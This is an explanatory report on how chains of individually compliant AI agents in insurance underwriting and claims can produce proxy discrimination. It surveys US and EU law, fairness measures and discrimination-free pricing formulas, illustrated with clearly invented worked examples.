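# Proxy discrimination in insurance pipelines built from individually compliant AI agents

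## Insurance decisions made by chains of AI agents

An insurer decides whether to cover a person, what to charge and, after a loss, whether to pay and how much. Laws in many countries restrict the grounds for these decisions, and race and sex are among the traits most often restricted. Insurers have long used statistical models for parts of this work, and some have recently begun to split a single decision among several AI agents. An agent is a software component, usually built around a language model, that carries out one part of a task and chooses some of its own steps. The pipeline is the full sequence of agents, models, rules and people between an application or claim and its outcome.

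State regulators in the United States coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to insure someone), pricing, marketing, customer service, claims handling and fraud detection among the areas where insurers use AI. The draft minutes of a regulators' meeting in August, NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), record a distinction between three kinds of AI made by Edin Imsirovic of the credit-rating agency AM Best. Predictive AI scores, ranks or flags; generative AI summarises documents or extracts details from them; and agentic AI works through a series of steps, uses tools and moves a case forward. A pipeline may well contain all three. Imsirovic worried that, with agentic AI, one error can trigger others and spread through a workflow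 before a person can intervene.

### One claim and one application

Suppose a pipe bursts in a rented flat and the tenant claims for ruined furniture. An intake agent reads the form, the photographs and the plumber's invoice, and produces a record of the policy number, date, address, cause and amount. That record is the first handoff, meaning anything one step passes to the next. A second agent condenses the record and the tenant's own account into a paragraph. A triage agent reads the paragraph and passes on a route, which might be immediate payment, ordinary handling or investigation. The route largely determines how long the tenant waits. A damage model then passes on an estimated cost, and a fraud check passes on a score, with a flag if the score crosses a threshold. The decision step, which may be an agent, a fixed rule or a claims handler, combines all of this and pays, pays in part,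 asks for more documents or refuses. A last agent receives the decision with a reason code and writes the letter. If the letter is vague, the tenant may not know what to contest.

Each handoff leaves something out, and some add something. The triage agent in this example receives only a paragraph about the photographs, not the photographs themselves. Suppose the tenant explained, in halting English, that she reported the leak late because she was abroad, and an agent summarised this as "claimant gave no clear reason for the delay". The fraud check would then receive that judgement without the tenant's explanation.

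An application for home insurance goes through much the same sequence. The intake step turns the form, the inspection photographs and data bought from outside firms into a record. The summary describes the house. Triage sends the file to an instant quote, to a human underwriter or back to the broker. A risk model produces a score, which a pricing model uses to calculate a premium, and the fraud check reports any mismatch between the applicant's answers and outside records. The decision step offers cover, offers it with exclusions, or declines, and the letter sets out the terms. Errors are harder to find here than in claims, because the insurer does not learn whether a household it turned away would have been a good risk.

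Real systems match parts of this outline. Imsirovic told the NAIC meeting that insurers using AI in underwriting mostly use it to turn unstructured documents into structured data, and that in claims it helps adjusters with summaries. The American insurer AIG is building something closer to the whole chain. *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution* (Musselwhite, 2026) reported in May that AIG's chief executive, Peter Zaffino, gave the example of one agent for intake and data extraction, another to evaluate risk against AIG's guidelines, another to compare the price with portfolio targets, and a "collaboration agent" to combine their findings for a human underwriter. AIG was beta testing at the time. The results Zaffino cited for its earlier AI tool come from commercial property, where applicants are businesses, not households.

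### A system in use: Allianz's Project Nemo

Allianz, the German insurance group, uses a system called Project Nemo to handle claims for food that spoils when severe weather cuts the power. It went live in Australia in July 2025, for claims under 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imagined customer, Laura in Adelaide, who loses $250 worth of food in a 20-hour outage. A planner agent starts the workflow, and a cyber agent oversees data security. The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers spoiled food, the weather agent looks for a weather event that matches the claim, and the fraud agent looks for signs of fraud. The payout agent works out an amount and reports it to the planner. An audit agent then reviews the process and sends a summary of the agents' decisions to a member of staff, who decides on the payment. All of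 this takes less than five minutes from when Laura files.

A person at the end of the pipeline receives the seventh agent's summary of the other agents' work. How much that person decides is less clear, because Allianz has described it differently at different times. Its account of Laura's claim states, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." In March 2026, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* instead emphasized the escalation of potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. These descriptions can both be true if staff confirm every payment and senior handlers review the likely rejections. But if only likely rejections reach a person, nobody would check a claim that the system approved for too little.

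Allianz's accounts also differ on Nemo's present status. A set of questions and answers from Allianz (2026) lists the seven agents among the applications the group uses today. In an April announcement of an award, Allianz Australia (2026) wrote that Allianz had "piloted" the system in Australia and that it "has the potential" to cut processing times by around 80%. The group's earlier account had presented that reduction as already achieved. Allianz reports that management dashboards compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes. However, its accounts of Nemo give processing times and no results by customer group, so they don't show whether the system serves different groups equally well.

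Humans already have a smaller role in the group's German pet insurance business. Software reads the invoice, checks the key fields against the policy and sends uncertain cases to staff. Allianz says it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, and employees check samples.

Sources disagree about how common these systems are. In August 2026, Imsirovic described agentic AI as mostly in early pilots and low-stakes roles, such as chatbots that answer common questions. *Insurance AI's Next Test* (Blosfield, 2026), published that November, cites the head of the data-standards body ACORD as saying that insurers are "beginning to look toward" agentic AI. By contrast, *Cytora CEO says Zurich proves agentic AI is beyond pilots* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the view of a vendor's chief executive that his firm's deployment at Zurich Insurance shows the technology has left the experimental stage.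 He has a product to sell, and a single deployment at a large insurer is consistent with Imsirovic's description. Chains of agents that decide consumer cases are probably still uncommon, but they exist, and large insurers are building more.

### Protected attributes, proxies and three measures of fairness

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts or forbids different treatment. A proxy is permitted information that also helps to predict a protected attribute. The usual example is a postcode, which helps to predict storm damage and, where racial groups live apart, race. Proxy discrimination is different treatment of a protected group because permitted information stands in for the protected attribute. Legal definitions vary, and some people would also require intent, as one speaker did in the minutes of NCOIL, an association of American state legislators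 who work on insurance (NCOIL, 2021).

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when an agent adds ten points to the fraud score of every claimant of a certain religion. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A rule that sends every claim without a bank statement to investigation could qualify if members of a protected group more often lack bank accounts and the statements do little to detect fraud. The reinsurer Gen Re uses "disparate impact" more loosely, for any material difference in outcomes between members and non-members of a protected class. Under the definition above, such a difference would also have to lack sufficient justification.

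Common measures of whether outcomes differ can give conflicting results for the same set of decisions. The figures below are invented.

The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the reference group's rate. If an insurer pays 80 of 100 claims from group A within a day and 60 of 100 from group B, the ratio for group B is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, flags ratios below 0.80, including this one. The rule comes from federal guidelines on hiring, not from insurance law. The ratio can be calculated whatever the guidelines' legal status, which is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the employment statute, and the National Law Review reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November to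 rescind their interpretive parts.

Equal opportunity means that qualified members of each group have the same chance of a favourable outcome. For claims, "qualified" can mean valid. Suppose that groups A and B each file 100 claims, and that 90 of A's and 60 of B's are valid, perhaps because B's district had a flood that the policies exclude. The insurer pays 81 of A's valid claims, 54 of B's, and none of the invalid ones. A valid claim then has a 90% chance of being paid in either group, so equal opportunity holds, although the adverse impact ratio is 0.54 / 0.81, or about 0.67. However, if an earlier step in the same pipeline determined which claims were valid, the result would not reveal a bias in that step.

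Individual fairness ignores group averages and requires that people who are similar for the task have similar chances of each outcome. It needs an agreed measure of similarity. Suppose two tenants have the same policy and the same damage, their claims differ by ten dollars, and the agreed measure lets their chances of same-day payment differ by at most two percentage points. If one has a 90% chance and the other 70%, the condition fails, even if the two groups they belong to have identical averages. These chances are literal for language models, which can produce different answers to the same file on different runs. The hard part is agreeing on the measure, since someone must decide whether two people with the same damage and different postcodes count as similar.

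### What "individually compliant" can mean

An insurer that calls one of its agents compliant may mean that the agent's inputs exclude the protected attribute, that the agent passes a component test (a fairness test of one step on its own), or that the vendor certifies the product. People easily confuse these meanings, but an agent can be compliant in one sense and not in another.

A triage agent might receive only each claim's postcode and amount, and send claims from postcode X to a slow queue and all others to a fast one. If postcode X accounts for 80% of group B's claims and 20% of group A's, the fast queue receives 20% of group B's claims and 80% of group A's, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.25. The agent is compliant in the first sense because race is not among its inputs, but it would fail any reasonable component test.

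Conversely, an agent that reads each claimant's race and sets a separate cut-off for each group so that 70% of both reach the fast queue has a ratio of exactly 1.0. It passes the component test but commits disparate treatment because it reads race.

Suppose a vendor tests the first agent, which relies on postcodes, on another company's customers. In both groups, half of these customers live in postcode X. Half of each group therefore reaches the fast queue, the ratio is 1.0, and the vendor certifies the agent in good faith. At the first insurer the ratio is still 0.25, because the certificate covers only a result on the vendor's data, in the vendor's set-up. Similarly, Imsirovic told the NAIC meeting that a company can keep the same model and still change the risk by giving the model better tools, more attempts or wider permissions, so approving the model may not be the same as approving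 the deployment. An insurer that wants to check for itself needs a contractual right to test, which he said can be hard to obtain.

Regulators do not let insurers rely on a vendor's assurances. According to NAIC, insurers that use AI remain responsible for complying with the law, including the rules against unfair discrimination. NAIC is working on a registry of vendors that supply models and data, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that it is not meant to relieve insurers of their own checks. *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, from the law firm Fenwick, notes that insurance departments had no direct authority over the vendors at the start of 2026.

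Language models also complicate the first two meanings. Even after the race field is deleted from a form, a claimant's letter may still contain clues to race, such as a name, a turn of phrase or a mention of a place of worship, so "absent from the inputs" is hard to establish for any agent that reads free text. The result of a component test applies only to the cases tested, so a fraud check that treats groups alike across all claims may treat them differently across the claims that triage sends to it.

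Unlike a component test, an end-to-end test applies a fairness measure to the final outcomes that customers receive from the whole pipeline. The question is whether those outcomes can fail an end-to-end test of the adverse impact ratio, equal opportunity or individual fairness even when every component meets the same one of three conditions: it has no protected attribute among its inputs, it passes its own fairness test, or it has a vendor's certificate.

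## What insurance law treats as unfair discrimination

An American employer may not reject an applicant because she might become pregnant and take a long leave, even if the prediction is statistically sound. Insurers work under a different rule because predicting what a customer will cost is the core of their business. An insurer sells a policy before it knows what the claims will cost, so it estimates the cost by sorting customers into groups, such as owners of brick houses and owners of wooden ones. Lenders also price risk, but they know how much money they are lending.

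State insurance law in the United States forbids insurers to charge different prices for similar risks and, separately, to use certain traits. It therefore permits many price differences between groups. Federal employment and housing law have recognised disparate impact claims, though the federal position is changing. State insurance law generally offers no such claim, according to *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020).

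### Actuarial justification

States do most of the insurance regulation in the United States. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a state insurance law overrides a conflicting federal law unless the federal law is specifically about insurance. The states' common standard is that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (Chibanda, 2022), a Casualty Actuarial Society paper, quotes the NAIC's model rating law for property and casualty insurance, which defines discrimination as unfair if, after allowing for practical limits, "price differentials fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". A price difference is actuarially justified when evidence about expected costs supports it.

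"Discrimination" here has its older, neutral sense of telling things apart. Chibanda imagines an insurer that charges more for red cars although its data show no link between colour and losses. That is unfair discrimination even if every racial group owns the same share of red cars. But charging young drivers more meets the cost-based standard where age predicts claims, even though a minority group with a younger population will pay more on average. Actuaries call that higher average a disproportionate impact, and the standard does not forbid it.

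The standard governs prices, but a pipeline also makes other decisions, such as when a triage agent sends a claim to investigation. In Connecticut, for example, rating laws cover premiums, while a separate unfair-practices act sets the standards for investigating and settling claims (Connecticut Insurance Department, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, 2024).

### Forbidden traits

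A rule that rates must reflect cost does not by itself stop insurers from pricing by race. Chibanda points out that neither the 1945 Act nor NAIC's 1947 model act stopped insurers from using protected traits to set rates. The model act did forbid insurers to restrict coverage because of race, national origin, religion, sex or marital status. Without more specific rules, an insurer could have argued that any trait was acceptable if it predicted losses.

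States closed that gap unevenly by listing traits that insurers may not use. Chibanda compared state laws on race in personal car insurance and found at least some prohibition in every state. Some states restrict the use of race in renewals or cancellations but not in rating, though regulators there may still object when an insurer files its rates.

Insurers may not use a trait on such a list even when it predicts losses. As Prince and Schwarcz observe, the lists would otherwise be redundant, because the general standard already rules out traits that don't predict losses. Their clearest example is domestic violence. Insurers once charged victims more, or refused to cover them, because victims faced a higher risk of death, injury and property damage. Many states banned the practice anyway. Several also ban sex as a factor in car insurance, although young women tend to drive more safely than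 young men.

Under the federal Affordable Care Act, health insurers may vary premiums by only four factors: whether the plan covers an individual or a family, the rating area, age and smoking. A regulator therefore need not ask whether some new piece of data is a proxy for illness. Car, home and life insurers, by contrast, may generally use any factor that isn't on a list of banned traits. They rarely collect data on race, religion or national origin, so if race affects their prices, it usually does so through other information.

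### Competing definitions of proxy discrimination

Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, an insurer discriminates by proxy when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the insurer at least partly because of its link to the protected trait. In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, genetic variants that raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so the model discriminates by proxy on genetic information. It probably does not discriminate by proxy on race, even though most of the people who pay more are Black. If the insurer added race to the model, membership would predict claims as well as before, but adding the genetic information would probably stop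 membership from predicting them.

Prince and Schwarcz also separate the reasons why a protected trait might predict an outcome:

- *Causal:* the trait itself produces the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. A model without the gene may pick up visits to a patients' website.
- *Opaque:* the trait stands for something that nobody can yet measure well. Sex predicts car claims partly because it tracks careful driving. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation to state legislators, gave the example of a car insurer whose model picks up purchases at a men's clothing store.
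- *Indirect:* the trait stands for something measurable that the insurer has not collected. If the insurer collects it, the proxy loses its use.

Several of these can operate in the same model. Prince and Schwarcz admit that it is very hard to identify them in practice.

Their definition does not require intent, a point the industry disputes. Chibanda reports that the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade body, relies on the definition in *McWright v. Alexander*, where the court described a proxy as a criterion so closely tied to the disfavoured group that using it amounts to open discrimination. The court's example was grey hair as a proxy for age. Chibanda reads this definition as requiring intent, as did NCOIL's draft definition of April 2021. The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, at first equated proxy discrimination with disparate impact. In 2021 it narrowed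 its definition to "unnecessary, disproportionate outcomes", such as those caused by a factor that stops predicting risk once the model accounts for race.

The choice of definition matters for pipelines. If an insurer buys an intake agent from one firm and a fraud check from another, quite possibly nobody chose any input because of its link to race. A definition that requires intent would then find no proxy discrimination, regardless of the outcomes.

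Colorado wrote its own definition into a statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021). Unfair discrimination there includes conduct with these four elements:

1. The insurer uses one or more external sources of consumer data, or algorithms or predictive models that draw on them. The statute's examples of external data include credit scores, purchasing habits, occupation and "locations".
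2. What it uses correlates with membership of a protected group, defined by a trait such as race, ethnic origin, religion, sex, disability or gender identity.
3. The use results in a disproportionately negative outcome for that group.
4. The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

The definition requires neither intent nor an explanation of why the data predict losses. The fourth element preserves a form of actuarial justification, but the statute sets no numerical threshold for reasonable correlation. Because the definition begins with the word "include", other conduct may also count as unfair discrimination.

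The statute covers most of a consumer pipeline, since "insurance practice" includes marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims management. It also refers to the use of "one or more" sources, so a regulator could plausibly examine several agents together. However, it is unclear whether each source must correlate with race or whether a correlation in the combination is enough. The statute defines an algorithm as a computational process that "informs human decision making", and an agent that writes a summary for another agent may inform no human. If that agent does not calculate probabilities either, it may not be a predictive model. The statute's general ban on unfair discrimination in any insurance practice would still apply.

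The statute exempts title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies. Life and disability insurers may still use medical and occupational information that has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to mortality or illness. Insurers may also keep traditional underwriting practices and long-established ways of settling claims without testing them, but this exemption from testing does not cover a practice that is tested as part of an algorithm that also uses external data. The statute took effect on 7 September 2021, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), but its specific ban on discriminatory uses of external data operates through rules that the insurance commissioner adopts.

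### One territory factor under each definition

Suppose a home insurer divides a city into North and South. Expected yearly losses average $1,000 per home in the North and $1,200 in the South. Ignoring expenses, the insurer charges exactly those amounts. Two racial groups, A and B, are equally large. Three-quarters of group A live in the North, and three-quarters of group B live in the South. Members of group A then pay $1,050 on average, and members of group B pay $1,150. These figures and the explanations that follow are invented.

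In one version of the case, the South gets more hail, so any home there has expected losses of $1,200, whoever owns it. The territory factor would predict just as well if the insurer also knew each owner's race, so for Prince and Schwarcz it is not a proxy for race. The case meets part of Colorado's definition, because the insurer uses a location that correlates with race and group B does worse. But the $200 price difference equals the difference in losses, so the outcome probably does not exceed a reasonable correlation.

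Now suppose hail is the same everywhere and losses differ because some roofs are older. Banks long refused repair loans to group B, so in both territories expected losses are $1,300 for a home owned by a member of B and $900 for one owned by a member of A. The average is still $1,200 in the South, because 0.75 × 1,300 + 0.25 × 900 = 1,200, and $1,000 in the North. But within each group, territory now predicts nothing. It is useful only because it tracks race. Prince and Schwarcz would call its use indirect proxy discrimination, since the insurer could have recorded the age of the roofs. Without the territory factor everyone would pay $1,100, so the factor costs group B an average of $50 a home and saves group A the same amount.

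The result under Colorado's definition is harder to predict. The insurer would argue that its prices match losses in each territory exactly. A regulator might answer that a correlation that exists only because of race is not "reasonable". The statutory text supports either reading. The insurer might also claim the exemption for traditional underwriting, but the statute lists locations as external data.

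In a last version of the example, the South has hail again, and the insurer charges $1,400 there because few rivals sell in the area and customers of both groups have little choice. Group B now pays $200 more than group A on average, but losses explain only $100 of the difference. This violates the cost-based standard and very probably Colorado's. It is still not proxy discrimination on race under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, because the extra profit comes from weak competition and not from anything the territory reveals about race.

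| Why the South costs more | Cost-based standard | Prince and Schwarcz's definition | Colorado's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hail; price follows losses | Permitted | Not a proxy for race | Probably permitted |
| Old roofs, linked to race; price follows average losses | Permitted on the insurer's data | Proxy for race | Unclear |
| Hail; price exceeds losses | Forbidden | Not a proxy for race | Very probably forbidden |

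A definition that requires intent would cover none of these unless the insurer drew the boundary in order to charge group B more. Chibanda gives redlining as a historical example of that. From the 1930s, American housing officials graded neighbourhoods for mortgage insurance, and their underwriting manual warned against "inharmonious racial groups".

If price follows losses, an insurer with no data on race or roofs would see identical records in the hail and old-roof versions. It could show that its rates follow cost in both, but it would not know which case it was in. Real factors may also fall between the two. Chibanda describes a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study of car insurance, which found that credit-based scores lost some, but not all, of their predictive power once the model included race, ethnicity and income. Under Prince and Schwarcz's wording, a factor's usefulness need only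 derive "at least in part" from the protected trait.

### Who answers for a vendor's component

In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI, for states to issue as their own. Connecticut's version, issued in February 2024, explains how existing law applies and adds no new definition of unfair discrimination. The rating laws apply whatever method the insurer used to develop its rates, and the insurer is responsible for the result. The state's insurance department also expects each insurer to have a written programme that covers AI systems "whether developed by the Insurer or a Third Party".

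The Connecticut bulletin defines an AI system broadly enough to include one that only produces text, provided the text influences decisions, so a summarising agent counts. It calls for methods to find errors and bias in each model, and also "unfair discrimination in the decisions and outcomes" that result. An insurer that checked each agent but not the final decisions would not meet the second expectation. However, the bulletin's term "Adverse Consumer Outcome" covers only decisions that already break an insurance standard, so a large gap between groups would not qualify on its own.

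New York's regulator issued Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024 to all insurers authorised in the state, health maintenance organisations and some others. Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7* (2024) notes that the letter does not follow the NAIC bulletin. Under the letter, insurers should analyse external data and AI systems for unfair and unlawful discrimination and demonstrate that both are actuarially valid. According to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024), they should also have a governance framework to oversee the "overall outcomes" of using them. The insurer remains responsible under the letter when a vendor supplies the tool, and the vendor's assurance that it does not discriminate is not enough.

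The New York letter therefore concerns outcomes as well as models. *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the letter's subject as underwriting and pricing. A claims pipeline like the one for the burst pipe would fall outside it, though New York's other insurance laws would still apply, as would Connecticut's bulletin and Colorado's statute in those states. The Colorado statute also puts its duties on the insurer, and it defines unfair discrimination by the outcome of using data in an insurance practice.

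All these texts predate Allianz's seven-agent system, and insurers must work out for themselves how they apply to handoffs.

### Colorado's general AI law

Colorado also has a general law on automated decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May to replace the state's AI Act of 2024. It covers consequential decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and insurance. Businesses must tell consumers when automated technology materially influences such a decision, explain adverse outcomes within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a pending legal challenge by x.AI could delay it.

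The new law largely does not reach insurers in practice, because an insurer subject to the 2021 insurance statute counts as compliant with it "in the practice of insurance". Holland & Knight (2026) describes such accommodations as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 law. Insurers must still follow the new law when they hire staff, and those outside the 2021 statute must still explain adverse insurance decisions. The insurance commissioner may write separate notice rules. Health insurers also face another Colorado law this year, on the use of AI to review whether treatment is necessary, which is summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

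The exemption covers insurers and their affiliates, but not independent vendors. A vendor may therefore still owe its insurance customers documentation about the system's intended uses, training data and known limits. In discrimination suits under other state laws, the new law divides fault between the developer and the business that uses the system. It also voids contract terms that would shift the cost of one party's own discriminatory acts to the other. But a firm is not a "developer" if its component becomes part of a decision system without the firm's actual knowledge.

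The law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, routine routing and customer-service triage that do not materially influence the outcome, and technologies used for fraud prevention. Several steps in the burst-pipe claim resemble these exclusions. If insurers were subject to the law, they could argue step by step that much of a pipeline lay outside it, and the dispute would depend on whether each step materially influenced the decision.

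### Indirect discrimination in the European Union and Britain

European law requires businesses to justify practices that disadvantage a group. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers goods and services, an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Great Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test, which requires the means to be proportionate. The Act also has exceptions for age and disability that let insurers rely on relevant information about risk, but it has no such exception for race.

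This test would probably permit the territory factor in the hail version where price follows losses. The old-roof version would be harder to defend under this test than under the American cost-based standard, because the insurer would have to show that it needed the factor, and a claimant would not have to prove that territory predicted losses only because of race. A court could ask why the insurer had not recorded the age of the roofs instead.

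EU law has gone further on sex and removed the actuarial defence for direct price differences. A 2004 directive required equal premiums for men and women but let member states permit differences where accurate data showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged this exception. In March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that an exception with no end date contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment, and declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. The ruling applies even where the statistics are sound. Britain amended its Equality Act to comply.

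The ruling left open what insurers could do with information that correlates with sex. In guidelines adopted in December 2011, the European Commission took the view that they could use such information if it was a genuine risk factor in its own right. A car insurer could charge more for a powerful engine, even if more men drive powerful cars, but could not use a driver's height or weight. This is close to Prince and Schwarcz's distinction. Shopping at a men's clothing store, their example, would fail the Commission's test because where people buy clothes doesn't affect their risk of crashing.

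The EU's AI Act classes AI for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, but does not list car insurance, home insurance or claims handling. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, examine training data for bias and make human oversight possible, and insurers that deploy them must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people, so an insurer may have to classify each agent in a pipeline separately.

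These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them. Monitaur, which sells AI-governance software, describes a delay that gives insurers a "16-month runway", which would end in December 2027 if counted from the original date.

### The dispute over actuarial justification

Insurers' first defence of cost-based pricing is that they need it to stay in business. Suppose a regulator made the insurer in the hail version charge $1,100 everywhere. A rival could advertise only in the North, offer $1,000 and take those customers. The original insurer would be left with southern homes that cost $1,200 each to insure, and would lose $100 on every one. Economists call this adverse selection. Cost-based pricing also gives owners a reason to fit stronger roofs if doing so lowers their premiums. Prince and Schwarcz, who are critics of proxy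 discrimination, accept that pricing by risk can help limit adverse selection and encourage such precautions. Colorado's legislature told the commissioner to consider how the rules would affect insurers' solvency.

A requirement to prove why a factor predicts losses could also be impossible to meet in practice, because actuarial models find correlations, not causes. Chibanda notes that the best way to establish a cause is a randomised trial, which would be impractical in property and casualty insurance. It is also unclear how strongly a factor would have to correlate with race before an insurer had to drop it. Almost everything about where and how people live correlates with race to some degree, so a strict rule might leave insurers with few factors to use.

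Consumer advocates reply that a factor's correlation with losses does not show that it measures risk fairly. The Center for Economic Justice illustrates this with a factor that loses its predictive power once race is in the model. The old-roof version above has the same structure. Its territory prices exactly match the average cost of each area but do not match the cost of any individual home. A member of group A in the South pays $1,200 to insure a home with expected losses of $900. A defence based on averages would use accurate figures but leave out both this difference and the bank's past refusals.

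Insurance law also recognises values other than cost. The bans on charging victims of domestic violence more, and on most health-based premiums, are meant to spread some people's higher costs across everyone else. Prince and Schwarcz argue that such laws aim to prevent certain outcomes, so a proxy that reproduces a forbidden outcome defeats them, whatever the insurer intended. They also cite the legal scholar Peter Siegelman, who considers adverse selection a smaller threat than people often predict. A ban that binds every insurer and covers marketing as well as pricing also makes it harder for rivals to lure away the customers who cost least to insure.

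The advocates' suspicion is wrong about some factors. Prince and Schwarcz judge that much of the available evidence suggests credit scores measure how careful people are, although critics often allege that they are proxies for race and income. An earlier study that Schwarcz co-wrote found that one insurer's scores did not act as a proxy for income, but the Federal Trade Commission's results suggest that scores do act partly as a proxy for race. On this evidence, it would be wrong to condemn or clear a factor based only on its correlation with race or its ability to predict losses. An insurer has to examine the particular factor, which requires some information about race.

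Actuarial justification is even weaker after a customer has made a claim. The policy determines what the insurer owes, so a neighbourhood's higher average losses do not justify paying a valid claim there late or in part. An insurer could defend a fraud check by showing that its flags find fraud accurately enough to justify the delay they cause. It would need separate evidence for this, because the loss data used to set premiums does not measure the flags' accuracy.

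## Mathematical evidence: how a removed attribute returns through proxies

In the old-roof example above, territory was a proxy for race even though the insurer had no data on race. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for this effect, which an analyst can use to calculate how much of a price depends on a protected attribute that the insurer left out.

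### Three prices for one customer

Write Y for a customer's claims cost, X for the information an insurer may use, and D for the protected attribute. The formulas define three prices:

- *Best-estimate price:* μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d]. This is the expected cost of customers in group d who have the permitted characteristics x.
- *Unaware price:* μ(x) = E[Y | X = x]. This is the expected cost of all customers with characteristics x, whatever their group.
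- *Discrimination-free price:* Σ μ(x, d) × w(d), summed over the groups d. This is an average of the groups' best-estimate prices, with the same weights w(d) for every customer. The usual weights are each group's share of all customers.

An insurer can calculate the unaware price without knowing anyone's group, so it complies with a ban on using D. But by the rules of probability it also equals

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x),

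where P(d | x) is the share of group d among customers with characteristics x. The unaware price is therefore also an average of the groups' best-estimate prices, and its weights depend on how likely a customer with those characteristics is to belong to each group. Nobody at the insurer has to estimate that likelihood. The average claim in a territory already reflects the mix of people who live there, and a model fitted to the claims reproduces it. The discrimination-free price breaks this link, because its weights don't change with x.

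Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented health insurance data. Women make up 85% of the smokers and 30% of the non-smokers, and they claim more often than men. If the insurer ignores gender, claim frequency is 0.229 for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers. If it instead averages over gender using the same weights for smokers and non-smokers, the figures are 0.200 and 0.184. About 70% of the apparent effect of smoking was therefore due to gender.

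### A worked example

Suppose an insurer covers two territories with equal numbers of customers. The figures are invented.

| | Territory 1 | Territory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, group A | $400 | $500 |
| Expected cost, group B | $600 | $700 |
| Group B's share of customers | 20% | 80% |
| Unaware price | $440 | $660 |
| Discrimination-free price | $500 | $600 |

The unaware price is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 = $440 in territory 1 and 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 700 = $660 in territory 2. Half of all customers belong to group B, so the discrimination-free price weights each group by one half in both territories.

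For members of the same group, living in territory 2 adds $100 to expected costs. The discrimination-free prices differ by that amount, but the unaware prices differ by $220. The other $120 comes from proxying. People in territory 2 pay it because they are more likely to belong to group B.

A member of group A in territory 2 has expected costs of $500 but pays an unaware price of $660. A member of group B in territory 1 has expected costs of $600 but pays $440. Proxying therefore harms some members of the group with lower expected costs and benefits some members of the group with higher expected costs.

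Under unaware pricing, group B pays $616 on average and group A pays $484, a gap of $132. Discrimination-free pricing reduces the gap to $60 ($580 against $520). The rest remains because 80% of group B but only 20% of group A live in the territory that is more expensive for everyone. Proxy discrimination in this mathematical sense concerns how an insurer arrives at a price, so demographic disparity, the difference between what the groups pay, can persist without any proxying.

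Removing proxying can widen the gap between the groups' average prices. Suppose territory 2 were the cheaper one, with expected costs of $400 for group A and $500 for group B, compared with $500 and $600 in territory 1. The unaware prices would be $520 in territory 1 and $480 in territory 2, and group B would pay $24 less than group A on average. The discrimination-free prices would be $550 and $450, and group B would pay $60 less on average.

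### When proxying occurs, and what removing it costs

*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) gives two necessary conditions for proxying. The permitted information must carry some information about the protected attribute, and expected costs must differ between groups among customers with the same permitted information. If group B made up half of each territory in the main example, the unaware prices would be $500 and $600, the same as the discrimination-free prices. The unaware and discrimination-free prices would also match if members of A and B in the same territory had the same expected costs.

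When hail explains the losses, race makes no difference within a territory, so the discrimination-free prices are the $1,000 and $1,200 the insurer already charges. When old roofs explain the losses, the discrimination-free price is $1,100 everywhere. In both cases, the formula gives the same result as Prince and Schwarcz's definition. However, Lindholm and colleagues don't claim that their definitions match any particular country's law, or argue that insurers should always apply the correction.

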